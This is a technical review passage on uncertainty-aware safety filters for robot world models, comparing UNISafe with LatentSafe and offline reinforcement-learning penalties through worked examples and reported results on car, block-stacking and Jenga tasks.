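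The ensemble only measures uncertainty and does not produce the rollout, so this false peak does not enter the imagined future. The large variance is a bigger problem, because the Gaussian then treats most of the disagreement between members as noise. With σ² = 16, two members whose means are 4 apart have a divergence of only 0.117, as calculated above. But if the real outcomes are two sharp points, a difference of 4 in the means is a serious disagreement about how likely each outcome is, with one member giving the landing a probability of 75% and the other 25%.

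Seo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. It applies to every prediction in their arm tasks, because the ensemble predicts a Gaussian for the random part of the latent state, which consists of 32 categorical variables with 32 possible categories each. The scores may still rank familiar transitions below unfamiliar ones, but they do not measure the entropy of the real distribution.

One response is to use a model that can represent several outcomes. In *WIMLE*, Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues (2026) say that model-based reinforcement learning often performs poorly partly because single-peaked models average over several possible futures. Their world model learns distributions with several peaks, and they estimate its uncertainty from an ensemble and repeated random samples. The method is meant for learning control tasks from less data, not for safety filtering. Using it in UNISafe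 would also mean giving up the exact formula that makes UNISafe's divergence quick to compute.

### Bias that looks like chance

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that the usual ways of separating ignorance from chance are incomplete even when the outcomes are Gaussian. Part of their argument follows from the training loss, which makes a network's predicted variance v settle at the average squared error. If the outcomes have a true variance of σ² and the predicted mean is off by a constant b, the average squared error is σ² + b², so v overstates the noise by b², which comes from the network's own error.

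Such a mistake often affects all ensemble members at once. Training methods usually favour smooth functions, so every member may flatten the same sharp change, whatever its starting weights. The disagreement between their means is then low. In a latent filter, the sharp change could occur when a gripper first touches a block.

The inflated variance also weakens any disagreement that remains. For the two members with means 4 apart and a true variance of 1, D is 0.675. If both also share an error of 3, they learn a variance of 1 + 9 = 10, and D falls to about 0.18, so the model's measured ignorance decreases even though the model is worse.

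Jiménez and colleagues show the effect on an artificial problem with one input. On the left, the true curve oscillates quickly with almost no noise, and on the right it is simple with strong noise. A good method should attribute uncertainty to ignorance on the left and to chance on the right. An ensemble that failed to fit the curve on the left instead estimated substantial noise and little epistemic uncertainty there. The researchers found the same pattern in a real dataset and with other methods.

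Jiménez and colleagues also object that an ensemble measures only part of the variation it should. Its members share one dataset, so their disagreement leaves out how much the predictions would change with a different set of recordings of the same kind. To estimate the missing part, they generated 20 datasets from the artificial problem and trained ten networks on each. The predictions varied more across these networks than an ordinary ensemble of ten suggested. Every method they tested underestimated the variation, including ensembles whose members train on resampled versions of the data.

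UNISafe's ensemble has both weaknesses, since all its members train on the same recordings. The effect on a filter depends on where the errors occur. Because the threshold is set from held-out data, an ensemble that underestimated uncertainty by half everywhere would get a threshold half as high, which would cancel the error. But no single threshold can correct a score that is too low specifically where the dynamics change sharply.

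Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound, checking for bias separately, and using several methods together. Low disagreement would then not be a reason to trust the model, though high disagreement would still be a reason to distrust it. They also warn that a method can detect unfamiliar inputs without correctly separating the two kinds of uncertainty, because detection depends partly on how those inputs differ from the familiar ones. The same caution applies to the Dubins car comparison. Their evidence comes from ordinary regression problems, so it does not show how large the bias is in a learned latent space.

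### Do larger networks disagree less?

Kirsch raises a different problem. Suppose someone trains many networks, sorts them into groups, and measures the disagreement between the groups' average predictions. This disagreement shrinks as the groups get larger, and in the limit it is zero everywhere, including far from the training data. Averaging hides the differences between the networks, even though they have learned nothing about the unfamiliar inputs.

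Kirsch tested this on images with 24 networks that classify photographs of objects, grouping them in several ways, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, disagreement between them on unfamiliar pictures of house numbers shrank, and these pictures became somewhat harder to tell from familiar ones.

Kirsch suggests that a single wide network may behave like an ensemble because it averages over many internal units. In his experiments with small networks that recognise handwritten digits, the members of an ensemble disagreed less when the networks were wider, on both familiar and unfamiliar images, while accuracy stayed about the same. He also split one wide network into ten overlapping sub-networks by learning which weights each should keep. These disagreed nearly as much as a full ensemble of equally wide networks, which suggests that the wide network still contained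 the diversity but its output did not show it. Kirsch says this is consistent with his explanation but does not prove it.

For a filter, the loss of disagreement matters less if unfamiliar inputs still score higher than familiar ones. In the digit experiment, the wider ensembles distinguished digits from pictures of clothing slightly better, even though all their scores were lower. An engineer could compensate for the lower scores by recalibrating the threshold. But Kirsch also cites a study by Fellaji and Pennerath in which detection became clearly worse as networks trained on photographs grew larger, so the ranking is not always preserved.

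These results mainly cover classifiers, and they do not show whether UNISafe's networks are large enough for the effect to matter. The networks are small compared with a modern world model, but their widest layer is three times the size of the latent state, or about 4,600 units in the arm tasks. Anyone who replaces them with larger networks should at least set a new threshold.

### One network instead of several

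An evidential network estimates both kinds of uncertainty in one pass, without an ensemble. In the common version for regression, it predicts a mean, a noise variance and a number ν that acts like a count of the observations supporting the mean. The epistemic variance is the noise variance divided by ν. If the noise variance is 4, the epistemic variance is 0.04 for ν = 100 and 4 for ν = 1. The network should therefore predict a large noise variance and a large ν for a familiar random event, and a small ν for an unfamiliar event.

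*Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning* applies this idea in MUARL, which adds evidential outputs to TD-MPC2, a world model with a planner but no decoder. The planner samples action sequences and penalises both predicted safety violations and model uncertainty, adjusting the weight of each penalty automatically. In a navigation task with a simulated car, the evidential estimate detected unfamiliar situations markedly better than normalizing flows and ensembles. On the navigation tasks of Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated safety tests, MUARL variants had lower total safety costs than the baselines, with competitive task performance.

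The result is promising for robots with little computing power, but it does not show that an evidential network would outperform UNISafe's divergence. The two methods use different world models, and MUARL is a planner with penalties, while UNISafe is a filter with a safety value and a fallback policy.

Evidential networks also have a known weakness in how they learn ν. The recordings contain outcomes but no correct values of ν, so the learned values depend on an extra training term that someone has to choose. According to several analyses cited by Jiménez and colleagues, such estimates are meaningful only relative to one another. A filter can use relative values if its threshold is calibrated on held-out data, but ν must still be lower where there are no recordings, and the training data cannot guarantee that.

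Penalising uncertainty in a planner can make collisions more likely. In *Learning from World Feedback*, which tested four types of world model, penalties based on uncertainty about the dynamics raised the collision rate from 26% to 34%. This can happen even if the uncertainty estimate is perfect. A model may predict a crash into a familiar wall with low uncertainty and have high uncertainty about an empty corner absent from its training data, so the penalty pushes the planner towards the wall. Epistemic uncertainty indicates where a prediction may be false, so a filter still needs the margin function to detect dangers that the model predicts correctly.

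## How does uncertainty become part of the failure set?

In UNISafe, Seo and colleagues combine the margin function and the ensemble disagreement into a single margin and then solve the same safety Bellman equation as in LatentSafe.

### One more number in the state

The construction takes three steps:

- Attach an uncertainty u to every latent state. When action a leads from z to z', the new state is the pair (z', u'), where u' = D(z, a) is the ensemble disagreement about that transition.
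- Replace the margin l(z) with min{ l(z), κ(ε − u) }, where ε is the highest uncertainty the filter tolerates and κ is a positive constant.
- Solve the safety Bellman equation for the pairs (z, u), using the new margin.

The term κ(ε − u) is negative exactly when u exceeds ε. The new margin is therefore negative if the state looks like a known failure or if the transition into it was too uncertain. Seo and colleagues call the uncertain cases OOD failures, although some may be harmless.

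The earlier chain shows the effect. The world model wrongly predicted that B leads to the safe state D instead of the failed state C, which raised V(A) from −0.298 to 0.35. Suppose the ensemble disagreement is 1.5 for this false transition and 0.1 for all others, with κ = 1 and ε = 1. On entering D, the uncertainty term is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is lower than D's own margin of 0.6. Everywhere else the term is 0.9, too high to change any margin. With γ = 0.9 as before:

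- V(D) after the first step there = 0.6
- V(D) on entry = 0.1 × (−0.5) + 0.9 × min{−0.5, 0.6} = −0.5
- V(B) = 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × min{0.3, −0.5} = −0.42
- V(A) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × min{0.8, −0.42} = −0.298

A and B have their correct values again, although the model still predicts the wrong state and the uncertainty falls back to 0.1 one step after entry. The minimum over time keeps the −0.5. (The values match exactly only because −0.5 is also the margin of C.)

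The fallback policy also improves. In the version of the chain where B has a second action, which leads to the safe state E with margin 0.2, the policy previously wrongly preferred D. Now D has a value of −0.5 on entry, so the policy picks E, and V(B) is 0.21, its true value.

### Why the score belongs to the transition

State D is safe and the recordings cover it well, so a detector that scored only the predicted state would miss the false transition, as it would miss the Dubins car's jump. V(A) would then be 0.35 again. This is why Seo and colleagues score z and a together.

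Marking D itself as a failure would not work either. In the first version of the example, the robot could go from its starting state to A or straight to D, and D was the right choice. The model has low uncertainty about the direct transition, so the robot enters D with u = 0.1 and a value of 0.6. Whether a latent state can be trusted depends on the transition that led to it, so u has to be part of the state.

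### From the equation to a trained filter

The value network in UNISafe learns Q(z, a), the safety value of taking action a in latent state z. The uncertainty u is not an input to the network and affects it only through the margins stored with the imagined transitions.

Leaving out u could cause a problem because the exact solution gives D two values, −0.5 on entry and 0.6 afterwards, while a network whose only input is the latent state can give it only one. If both values appeared equally often in training, a squared-error loss would push the network's output towards their average, 0.05. The problem disappears if training assigns the uncertainty to the state and action that cause it (here, B and the move to D), because the disagreement depends only on those two inputs.

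At run time, the filter checks uncertainty and value separately. It rejects a proposed action if the disagreement about that action exceeds ε, or if the value of the predicted next state is too low. In the chain, the uncertainty check rejects the move from B to D. The value check has already rejected the move from A to B, because V(B) is −0.42.

The size of the penalty also matters, because discounting weakens its effect on the values of earlier states. Suppose a long run of states with margin 0.8 ends in a transition with u = 1.01, just above the threshold ε. The margin there is −0.01, so the value n steps earlier is 0.8 − 0.81γⁿ. Even with γ = 0.9999, this value is positive 125 or more steps before the transition. In their appendix, Seo and colleagues describe a flat penalty, which sets the margin to −κ whenever u exceeds ε. With κ = 1, the value n steps earlier is 0.8 − 1.8γⁿ, which is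 negative up to about 8,100 steps before the transition.

Both penalties also apply to unfamiliar places that are harmless. The Dubins car, which has to avoid an obstacle in the middle of the map, can safely drive off the edge, but the recordings do not cover the area outside. Seo and colleagues therefore tracked the car's true position and switched off the uncertainty penalty outside the map. A robot that had only camera images could not make this exception.

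### Setting the threshold

Seo and colleagues have no labelled examples of unfamiliar transitions, so they set ε from held-out recordings of familiar ones. Successive steps of a recording depend on one another and are not exchangeable, so the researchers treat each whole trajectory as one data point. Their calibration takes two quantiles:

- Within each held-out trajectory, they compute the disagreement at every step and take the 95th percentile, which at most 5% of the steps exceed. This is the trajectory's score.
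- They sort the scores of all N trajectories and set ε to the one with rank 0.95 × (N + 1), rounded up. With 99 trajectories, ε is the 95th smallest score.

For a new trajectory from the same distribution, there is at least a 95% chance that at least 95% of its transitions have a disagreement of ε or less. The table shows the settings for the three tasks, which use the same error level for both quantiles.

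| Task | Held-out trajectories | Error level | Rank of the score used as ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins car | 500 | 5% | 476th |
| Block plucking | 100 | 5% | 96th |
| Jenga | 30 | 10% | 28th |

The 95% chance is an average over possible calibration sets, and the chance for any one set can differ from it by more when the set is small. The standard deviation across sets is about one percentage point for the car and five for Jenga, according to the formula Seo and colleagues give.

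The guarantee also allows a false-alarm rate above 5%. Up to 5% of familiar trajectories may exceed ε at every step, and the rest may exceed it at 5% of their steps. The average rate could be as high as 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.75% of steps, and 19% for Jenga. A single step above ε makes an imagined path count as a failure, because the safety value depends on the path's worst moment.

Scoring each trajectory by its highest disagreement would give a stricter guarantee, with no step above ε in at least 95% of familiar trajectories. But the disagreement estimates are noisy, and Seo and colleagues report that this choice set ε so high that the filter classified many unfamiliar transitions as familiar.

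Neither version limits how many hazards the filter misses. An ensemble that gave every transition a disagreement of 0.7 would pass calibration. The threshold would be 0.7, no familiar trajectory would exceed it, and the filter would never detect anything unfamiliar. Mootz and colleagues could bound missed hazards because they calibrated on recorded hazards, but the bound covers only hazards like those.

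To test how much the exact threshold ε matters, Seo and colleagues raised and lowered it by 0.3 and retrained the car's safety value, using the experiment in which the recordings contain no failures. In the table, the share of safe states recognised is the true-positive rate, and the share of unsafe states recognised is the true-negative rate.

| Threshold | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised | Balanced accuracy |
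|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated ε | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| ε + 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| ε − 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

A threshold that is too low makes the filter reject some safe states, but one that is too high makes it miss more than half of the unsafe ones. The maximum over actions may explain this asymmetry, since it often avoids actions wrongly predicted to fail but selects those wrongly predicted to be safe. The calibration worked well here, although its guarantee covers only the less serious error.

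### Filters that must also reach a target

A robot can often satisfy a safety filter by standing still. A reach-avoid filter also requires that the robot can reach a target, such as a resting position away from the Jenga tower. Let g(z) be a score that is positive inside the target and negative outside it. Hsu and colleagues use the opposite signs, but with negative margins for failure, their equation becomes

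V(z) = min{ l(z), max{ g(z), max over a of V(z') } }

The inner part is positive if the robot is at the target now or can get there later. The outer minimum makes the value negative if the present state is a failure. A positive V therefore means the robot can reach the target without failing first.

The equation does not account for what happens after the system reaches the target, so the choice of target matters. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) points out that if the system can stay inside the target indefinitely, it can also stay indefinitely inside the set of states from which it can reach the target safely. That set is typically larger than the target.

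For reinforcement learning, Hsu and colleagues add a discount factor:

V(z) = (1−γ) min{ l(z), g(z) } + γ min{ l(z), max{ g(z), max over a of V(z') } }

Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe only on avoiding failures, and Hsu and colleagues' equation has no uncertainty term, but the two equations can be combined. Replacing l(z) with min{ l(z), κ(ε − u) } makes an uncertain transition on the way to the target count as a failure.

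Let D be the target in the chain, with g = 0.4 at D and −0.4 at A and B. The model still wrongly predicts that B leads to D, with the same uncertainties as before. The table compares three ways of using the uncertainty.

| Value | Uncertainty ignored | Added to the failure margin | Added only to the target score |
|---|---|---|---|
| V(D) on entry | 0.40 | −0.50 | 0.31 |
| V(B) | 0.23 | −0.40 | 0.23 |
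| V(A) | 0.17 | −0.40 | 0.17 |

If the filter ignores uncertainty, the false transition makes the target look reachable from A. Adding uncertainty to the failure margin stops this imagined arrival from counting. Adding it to the target score alone only delays the arrival by one step. The robot does not count as arriving when it enters D, but if it stays there, the next transition is familiar and the target score is positive again.

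Discounting makes this kind of filter cautious, because the term weighted 1−γ includes the negative target score of every state on the way to the target. Suppose a run of safe states with g = −0.4 leads to a target with value 0.4. The value n steps before the target is then −0.4 + 0.8γⁿ. With γ = 0.9, it turns negative seven steps away, even though the robot can still reach the target. The safety-only equation does not guarantee this caution. Hsu and colleagues also prove that the set of states with positive value approaches the correct set as γ approaches 1.

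Neither guarantee covers the errors of a neural network. In Hsu and colleagues' experiments, the network sometimes predicted a safe arrival but its policy failed. The rate of these false successes was 6.6% and 7.9% for two Dubins cars and 20% for a simulated lunar lander. To remove these errors, they simulated the policy from each new state and relied only on the simulated outcome. That works if the simulator is accurate. In a latent filter, the world model is the simulator, so this check could accept a hallucinated arrival unless it also accounted for the uncertainty of every step.

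The reach-avoid value ranks actions poorly once the target is out of reach. Suppose a robot can either wait far from the target, with l = 0.8 and g = −0.8, or crash close to it, with l = −0.5 and g = −0.3. Waiting has a value of −0.8 and crashing has a value of −0.5, so a policy that maximises this value crashes the robot. A reach-avoid filter may therefore need a second fallback policy that only avoids failure.

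Hsu and colleagues' equation assumes that each action has a single outcome. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach to random dynamics, with a value that is a lower bound on the probability of reaching the target safely.

### Earlier ways to penalise ignorance

Seo and colleagues took the idea of penalising uncertainty from offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of recordings and may exploit errors in the model. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) write the penalised reward as r − λu, where r is the original reward, u is the estimated uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They prove that if u is at least as large as the model's error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalised return in the model never exceeds its true return.

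In practice, nobody can verify that u is large enough. Yu and colleagues use the largest standard deviation that any ensemble member predicts and let the user choose λ. A similar measure, the maximum predicted variance, did poorly in the Dubins car comparison. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls ensemble disagreement the typical choice in such methods.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) sets a hard limit on ensemble disagreement. If the predictions of any two ensemble members differ by more than a user-tuned threshold, the model sends the imagined robot to an artificial state called HALT. The robot can never leave this state and receives a negative reward at every step.

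The difference matters at state B, where the robot can choose between D, which the model predicts falsely, and E, which is actually safe. The next table treats the margins as rewards, with γ = 0.9, a penalty strength of λ = 1 and a reward of −0.5 per step in HALT. The first three rows show discounted sums of rewards, and the last row shows safety values.

| Method | Move to D | Move to E | Choice |
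|---|---|---|---|
| Reward without a penalty | 6.0 | 2.0 | D |
| Penalty as in MOPO | 3.6 | 1.0 | D |
| HALT as in MOReL | −5.0 | 2.0 | E |
| UNISafe | −0.5 | 0.2 | E |

The false rewards at D outweigh MOPO's one-time penalty. A larger λ would fix this example, but how large it must be depends on how far ahead the robot plans. With γ = 0.9, E scores higher once λ exceeds about 2.9, but with γ = 0.9999, λ must exceed about 2,860.

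Hsu and colleagues had similar trouble when they trained a simulated particle to reach a target by minimising a sum of costs. It learned slowly with a failure cost of 0.1 and did well with a cost of 1. In another arrangement, with two thin obstacles, the policies still hit them when they started in the middle.

Yu and colleagues suggest that a policy may benefit from being able to take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. This makes sense when the goal is reward. In one test, the recordings showed a simulated cheetah running, and the policy had to make it run and jump. MOPO scored 4,017, while the best recording scored 1,809. For a safety filter, the same leniency is dangerous because the return to familiar states may be a hallucination, as with the Dubins car that jumped out of the rectangle.

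MOReL comes closer to UNISafe because nothing that happens after HALT can make up for entering it. But MOReL still adds up rewards, so a large reward collected beforehand can make entering HALT worthwhile, which UNISafe prevents by taking a minimum instead of a sum.

On 12 standard datasets, Kidambi and colleagues report an average score of 64.4 for MOReL and 36.6 for MOPO, although MOPO scored higher on all four simulated-cheetah datasets. These scores measure reward, not safety, and the two methods differ in more than their penalties. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) still uses a soft penalty, adapting MOPO to train policies for real robots.

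Seo and colleagues also tested whether a soft penalty could replace a filter. They trained a policy for the block-plucking task with LOMPO, a method similar to MOPO that works from images, and used UNISafe's own disagreement measure as the penalty. The policy failed in 63% of runs. Adding UNISafe as a filter reduced this to 26%, but left the task unfinished in another third of runs. Without the filter, the policy completed the task safely in only 36% of runs, so some of its failures may come from poor learning rather than the kind of penalty.

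## Does treating the unfamiliar as failure prevent accidents?

UNISafe made the LOMPO policy safer, but that experiment did not include LatentSafe, so any safety filter might have done the same. To find out what the uncertainty term adds, Seo and colleagues compared UNISafe with LatentSafe on three tasks: a Dubins car near an obstacle, a simulated arm with a stack of blocks, and a real arm playing Jenga.

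### A car that starts facing the obstacle

The car had to avoid the round obstacle near which LatentSafe had overestimated safety. Both filters trained on the same 1,000 expert trajectories and 50 random ones. Only the random trajectories entered states from which a crash was unavoidable, and these unsafe states made up 1.5% of the recordings.

Seo and colleagues then let each fallback policy drive from about 10,000 starting states in which a perfect controller would avoid the obstacle. They reported results separately for 181 hard starts, in which the car faces the obstacle.

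| Measure | LatentSafe | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe states classed as safe | 30% | 5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Safe drives, 181 hard starts | 63% | 82% |
| Safe drives, all starts | 98% | 97% |

From the hard starts, UNISafe kept the car safe about 148 times and LatentSafe about 114 times. This gap is too large to be sampling error. UNISafe still crashed in about 33 drives that a perfect controller would have survived.

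The bottom row is less favourable to UNISafe. If it covers all 10,000 starts, UNISafe crashed about 300 times and LatentSafe about 200. Only a small part of UNISafe's crashes came from the hard starts, so it must have crashed more often than LatentSafe from the easier ones. Because most starts are easy, a filter's average is a poor measure of its behaviour near the obstacle, but these figures also show that the uncertainty term did not help everywhere.

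Treating the unfamiliar as failure also made the filter more cautious. The balanced accuracies imply that UNISafe classed about 7% of safe states as unsafe, compared with about 2% for LatentSafe. UNISafe's figure would probably have been higher if the researchers had not used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside the map.

### How much data makes the penalty unnecessary?

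In an appendix, Seo and colleagues report repeating the experiment with different numbers of random trajectories, always using 1,000 expert trajectories. The last two columns show balanced accuracy.

| Random trajectories | Recorded states that are failures | LatentSafe | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 1.1% | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 1.9% | 0.75 | 0.92 |
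| 500 | 6.7% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Without any recorded failures, LatentSafe has no examples of what to avoid and does no better than guessing. UNISafe still reaches 0.84 because the model is uncertain about the region the experts avoided. Ten random trajectories raise UNISafe to 0.93, while LatentSafe needs between 100 and 500 to do as well. LatentSafe's drop from 0.84 to 0.75 as the random data doubled suggests results vary considerably between training runs, so small differences in this table mean little.

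With 500 random trajectories, the two filters are equally accurate. The uncertainty term therefore made up for missing data and added nothing once the trajectories covered the hazard well. Collecting 500 random trajectories is easy in a simulator, but on a real robot arm many of them would involve accidents.

### Plucking a block from a stack

In the second task, a simulated Franka arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. Observations came from two cameras and seven readings of the arm's position and gripper. A DreamerV3 policy, trained with a reward for the task and a mild penalty for failure, proposed the actions. The world model learned from 3,000 of this policy's trajectories, some safe and some unsafe.

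Seo and colleagues ran each method from 1,000 random starting positions. They trained the safe-data-only filter and its world model on 1,500 successful trajectories, which left uncertainty as the only sign of failure. CQL and COMBO are offline reinforcement learning methods that make the safety value pessimistic without estimating uncertainty. The last column shows the share of actions the filter overrode.

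| Method | Success | Failure | Incompletion | Overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| CQL | 63% | 33% | 4% | 2.3% |
| COMBO | 47% | 41% | 12% | 54.8% |
| Safe data only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 13.5% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| UNISafe with variance of means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |
| UNISafe with maximum predicted variance | 64% | 25% | 11% | 38.7% |
| UNISafe with a density estimate | 66% | 24% | 10% | 27.9% |
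| UNISafe with the Jensen–Rényi divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |

With 1,000 runs per method, the difference between two failure rates has a standard error of about two percentage points. The standard UNISafe, which uses the divergence, had a failure rate ten points lower than LatentSafe's, so the improvement is clear. The success rates of UNISafe and the safe-data-only filter, 72% and 71%, are too close to rank. The standard error accounts only for chance differences between starting positions, not for how much the rates would change if someone retrained the filters.

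The paper states that UNISafe achieves the lowest failure rates and model errors. This is true of the four UNISafe variants as a group, but the standard version, which uses the divergence, failed in 20% of runs, while the variant that uses the variance of means failed in 18%. The two-point gap is within sampling error, so the results do not show that the divergence prevents more accidents than the simpler variance measure, though it does leave far fewer runs unfinished.

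In this task, the filter that trained only on safe data and treated everything unfamiliar as dangerous failed about as often as LatentSafe, which also learned from labelled failures. Combining the two approaches, as UNISafe does, worked better than either alone.

The test is weaker evidence about new kinds of accident, because the recordings already contained many failures by the same policy on the same task. UNISafe's advantage here probably comes mostly from actions that the recordings cover poorly and that lead to familiar accidents.

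### Fewer accidents or fewer attempts?

A robot arm that never touches a stack of blocks cannot topple it. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of robot arms, therefore reports how often the arm touches an object relevant to the task and how often it violates a safety rule in the runs where it does. The overall violation rate is the product of these two rates. An arm that touches the blocks in 50% of its runs and topples them in 40% of those has an overall violation rate of 20%, the same as an arm that touches them in every run and topples them in 20%.

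Seo and colleagues do not report contact rates, but the share of failures among runs that ended in either success or failure is a rough substitute. This share was 41% without a filter, 31% with LatentSafe, 25% with the variance-of-means variant and 22% with standard UNISafe. UNISafe's improvement over LatentSafe therefore does not come only from runs timing out. Standard UNISafe also moves ahead of the variance-of-means variant on this measure, though the gap is still small enough to be chance.

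Compared with having no filter, UNISafe reduced failures by 21 points, while successes rose by 14 points and incompletions by seven. When UNISafe used the variance of means, failures fell by 23 points, but successes fell by four and incompletions rose by 27. Compared with LatentSafe, the standard UNISafe increased successes by only four points and incompletions by seven. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a toppled stack is than an unfinished task.

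UNISafe also overrode 37.7% of actions, about five times LatentSafe's rate, and its runs lasted about 96 steps on average instead of 70. Overriding more actions does not in itself make a robot safer, since COMBO overrode more than half of its actions and failed as often as the unfiltered policy.

To check whether UNISafe kept the robot in situations the world model could predict well, Seo and colleagues measured the model's average training loss on the resulting runs. The loss was 60.2 with LatentSafe, about the same as without a filter, and 43.1 with UNISafe. The lower loss supports the idea behind the method, but a robot that has stopped moving is also easy to predict. The variance variant, which left the most runs unfinished, had the lowest loss, at 39.1.

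### Other policies and harder blocks

A filter should work with any policy, so Seo and colleagues repeated the test with a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random ones. Their policy had learned by imitating 200 safe trajectories. They also built a harder version of the task in which the blocks varied in size, weight and friction. Each cell in the table gives the percentages of success, failure and incompletion, in that order.

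| Policy and task | No filter | Safe data only | LatentSafe | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, harder | 48 / 52 / 0 | 47 / 46 / 7 | 51 / 49 / 0 | 64 / 22 / 14 |
| Diffusion, standard | 52 / 44 / 4 | 50 / 38 / 12 | 42 / 51 / 7 | 57 / 15 / 28 |
| Diffusion, harder | 17 / 58 / 25 | 29 / 53 / 18 | 18 / 62 / 20 | 38 / 31 / 31 |

UNISafe had the fewest failures and the most successes in every row. Its advantage over LatentSafe was 27 to 36 points, compared with ten in the original test. On the harder task, the filter trained only on safe data lost most of its earlier benefit.

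With the diffusion policy, LatentSafe had a higher failure rate than no filter. On the standard task, failures rose from 44% without a filter to 51% with LatentSafe. This is consistent with the fallback policy choosing actions whose safety the world model overestimates. In one example from the harder task, the diffusion policy pulled the middle block in one direction until the top block was about to fall. LatentSafe intervened late with abrupt movements that caused a failure, while UNISafe intervened earlier and kept the block stable.

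The diffusion policy may also have taken the arm into less familiar situations, since the recordings for the original test came from the DreamerV3 policy. This could explain why UNISafe left 28% of the diffusion policy's runs unfinished on the standard task, compared with 8% of DreamerV3's. But the filter overrode almost the same share of actions with both policies, so the diffusion policy may instead have been worse at resuming the task after an intervention.

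### Pessimism without an uncertainty estimate

Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) adds a penalty to the training loss that favours recorded actions over others. For a single latent state and one recorded action, the penalty is proportional to

log Σ exp Q(z, a) − Q(z, recorded action)

where the sum runs over all actions. The penalty is large if an unrecorded action has a high value.

Suppose the recordings from state B of the earlier chain contain only the move to E, which has a true value of 0.2. The model falsely gives the move to D a value of 0.6, so the penalty is about 0.91. Lowering the value of the move to D to −0.5 reduces the penalty to 0.40, as intended. But raising the value of the move to E from its correct value of 0.2 to 0.5 reduces the penalty further, to 0.31.

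In ordinary reinforcement learning, this distortion may do little harm as long as the best action still ranks first. A safety filter also needs the value itself to be accurate, because zero is supposed to mark the boundary between states where failure can still be avoided and states where it cannot. Seo and colleagues found that the penalty made this boundary unreliable, so they used calibration data to choose a new threshold for each of these methods.

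The paper's version of CQL learned the safety value from recorded transitions alone. It overrode only 2.3% of actions and failed in 33% of runs. According to the paper, both offline methods, CQL and COMBO, did worse than LatentSafe. For CQL, the three-point difference in failures could be chance, but its success rate was also five points lower, which is stronger evidence. COMBO applied the same kind of penalty to transitions imagined by the world model and was worse on both measures. Neither method distinguishes unrecorded actions that the model predicts well from those it predicts badly, which ensemble disagreement is meant to do.

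LOMPO does penalise uncertainty. Without this penalty, the policy learned no meaningful behaviour because it overestimated its rewards. Even with the penalty, 95% of runs on the harder blocks ended in an accident. Adding UNISafe, trained on the same recordings, cut accidents to 36% of runs and raised successes from 5% to 41%. The remaining 23% of runs were incomplete.

### Jenga on a real arm

For the hardware test, a Franka arm had to pull an orange block out of a Jenga tower and place it on top. Seo and colleagues recorded 720 trajectories at 15 images per second: 480 successes, 90 failures, and 150 random movements that did not touch the tower. The blocks were always arranged the same way apart from small shifts, and the researchers say the filter would not work reliably on a very different tower.

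In the first trials, a person steered the arm with a virtual-reality controller while a filter checked each action. With UNISafe, the operator could make the precise movements needed to tilt and slide the block, but the filter corrected erratic actions that might have brought down the tower. LatentSafe allowed highly uncertain actions, and the tower fell. Videos of these trials on the project page, *UNISafe* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), show that a person can complete the task with the UNISafe filter on, but they are demonstrations without success rates.

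The researchers replayed the actions from 50 recorded runs in which the tower had collapsed, once with each filter. The tower fell in four replays with UNISafe (8%) and 41 with LatentSafe (82%). UNISafe overrode more than twice as many actions as LatentSafe. The researchers set UNISafe's threshold at 0.05 and LatentSafe's at 0.2, because LatentSafe's inflated values would otherwise have made it intervene too rarely. The higher threshold made LatentSafe more cautious, so it does not explain UNISafe's advantage.

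This is the largest difference in any of the three tasks, but the replays were open-loop, meaning the proposed actions were fixed in advance. Each command describes a change in the gripper's position, so once a filter has moved the arm off its recorded path, the remaining commands start from a different place and may miss the block. A real operator would see the tower and try again, perhaps by pushing from another side.

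The replays also cannot show how often UNISafe blocks safe actions the task requires, because every recording ended in a collapse. A filter that froze the arm at the first step would have had a failure rate of zero. *When World Models Lie* describes a later hardware test that also replayed successful runs, which can reveal unnecessary interventions. Those replays still did not reproduce UNISafe's stalling in the same paper's simulations, where the policy responded to what had happened and the filter repeatedly took over.

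## What if the ensemble agrees and is wrong?

UNISafe adds protection only where its ensemble members disagree about a transition. If they all make the same wrong prediction, disagreement stays low, the filter treats the transition as familiar, and the safety value can be as falsely optimistic as LatentSafe's.

### Why ensemble members share errors

Each member's prediction differs from the true outcome by an error that all members share plus an error of its own. Comparing the members reveals only their individual errors, because the shared error cancels. Suppose a car moves 1.5 metres per step while five networks predict 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 0.99 and 1.01 metres. The predictions have a standard deviation of about 6 millimetres, yet all of them are about half a metre short. Adding more networks of the same kind would not remove the shared error.

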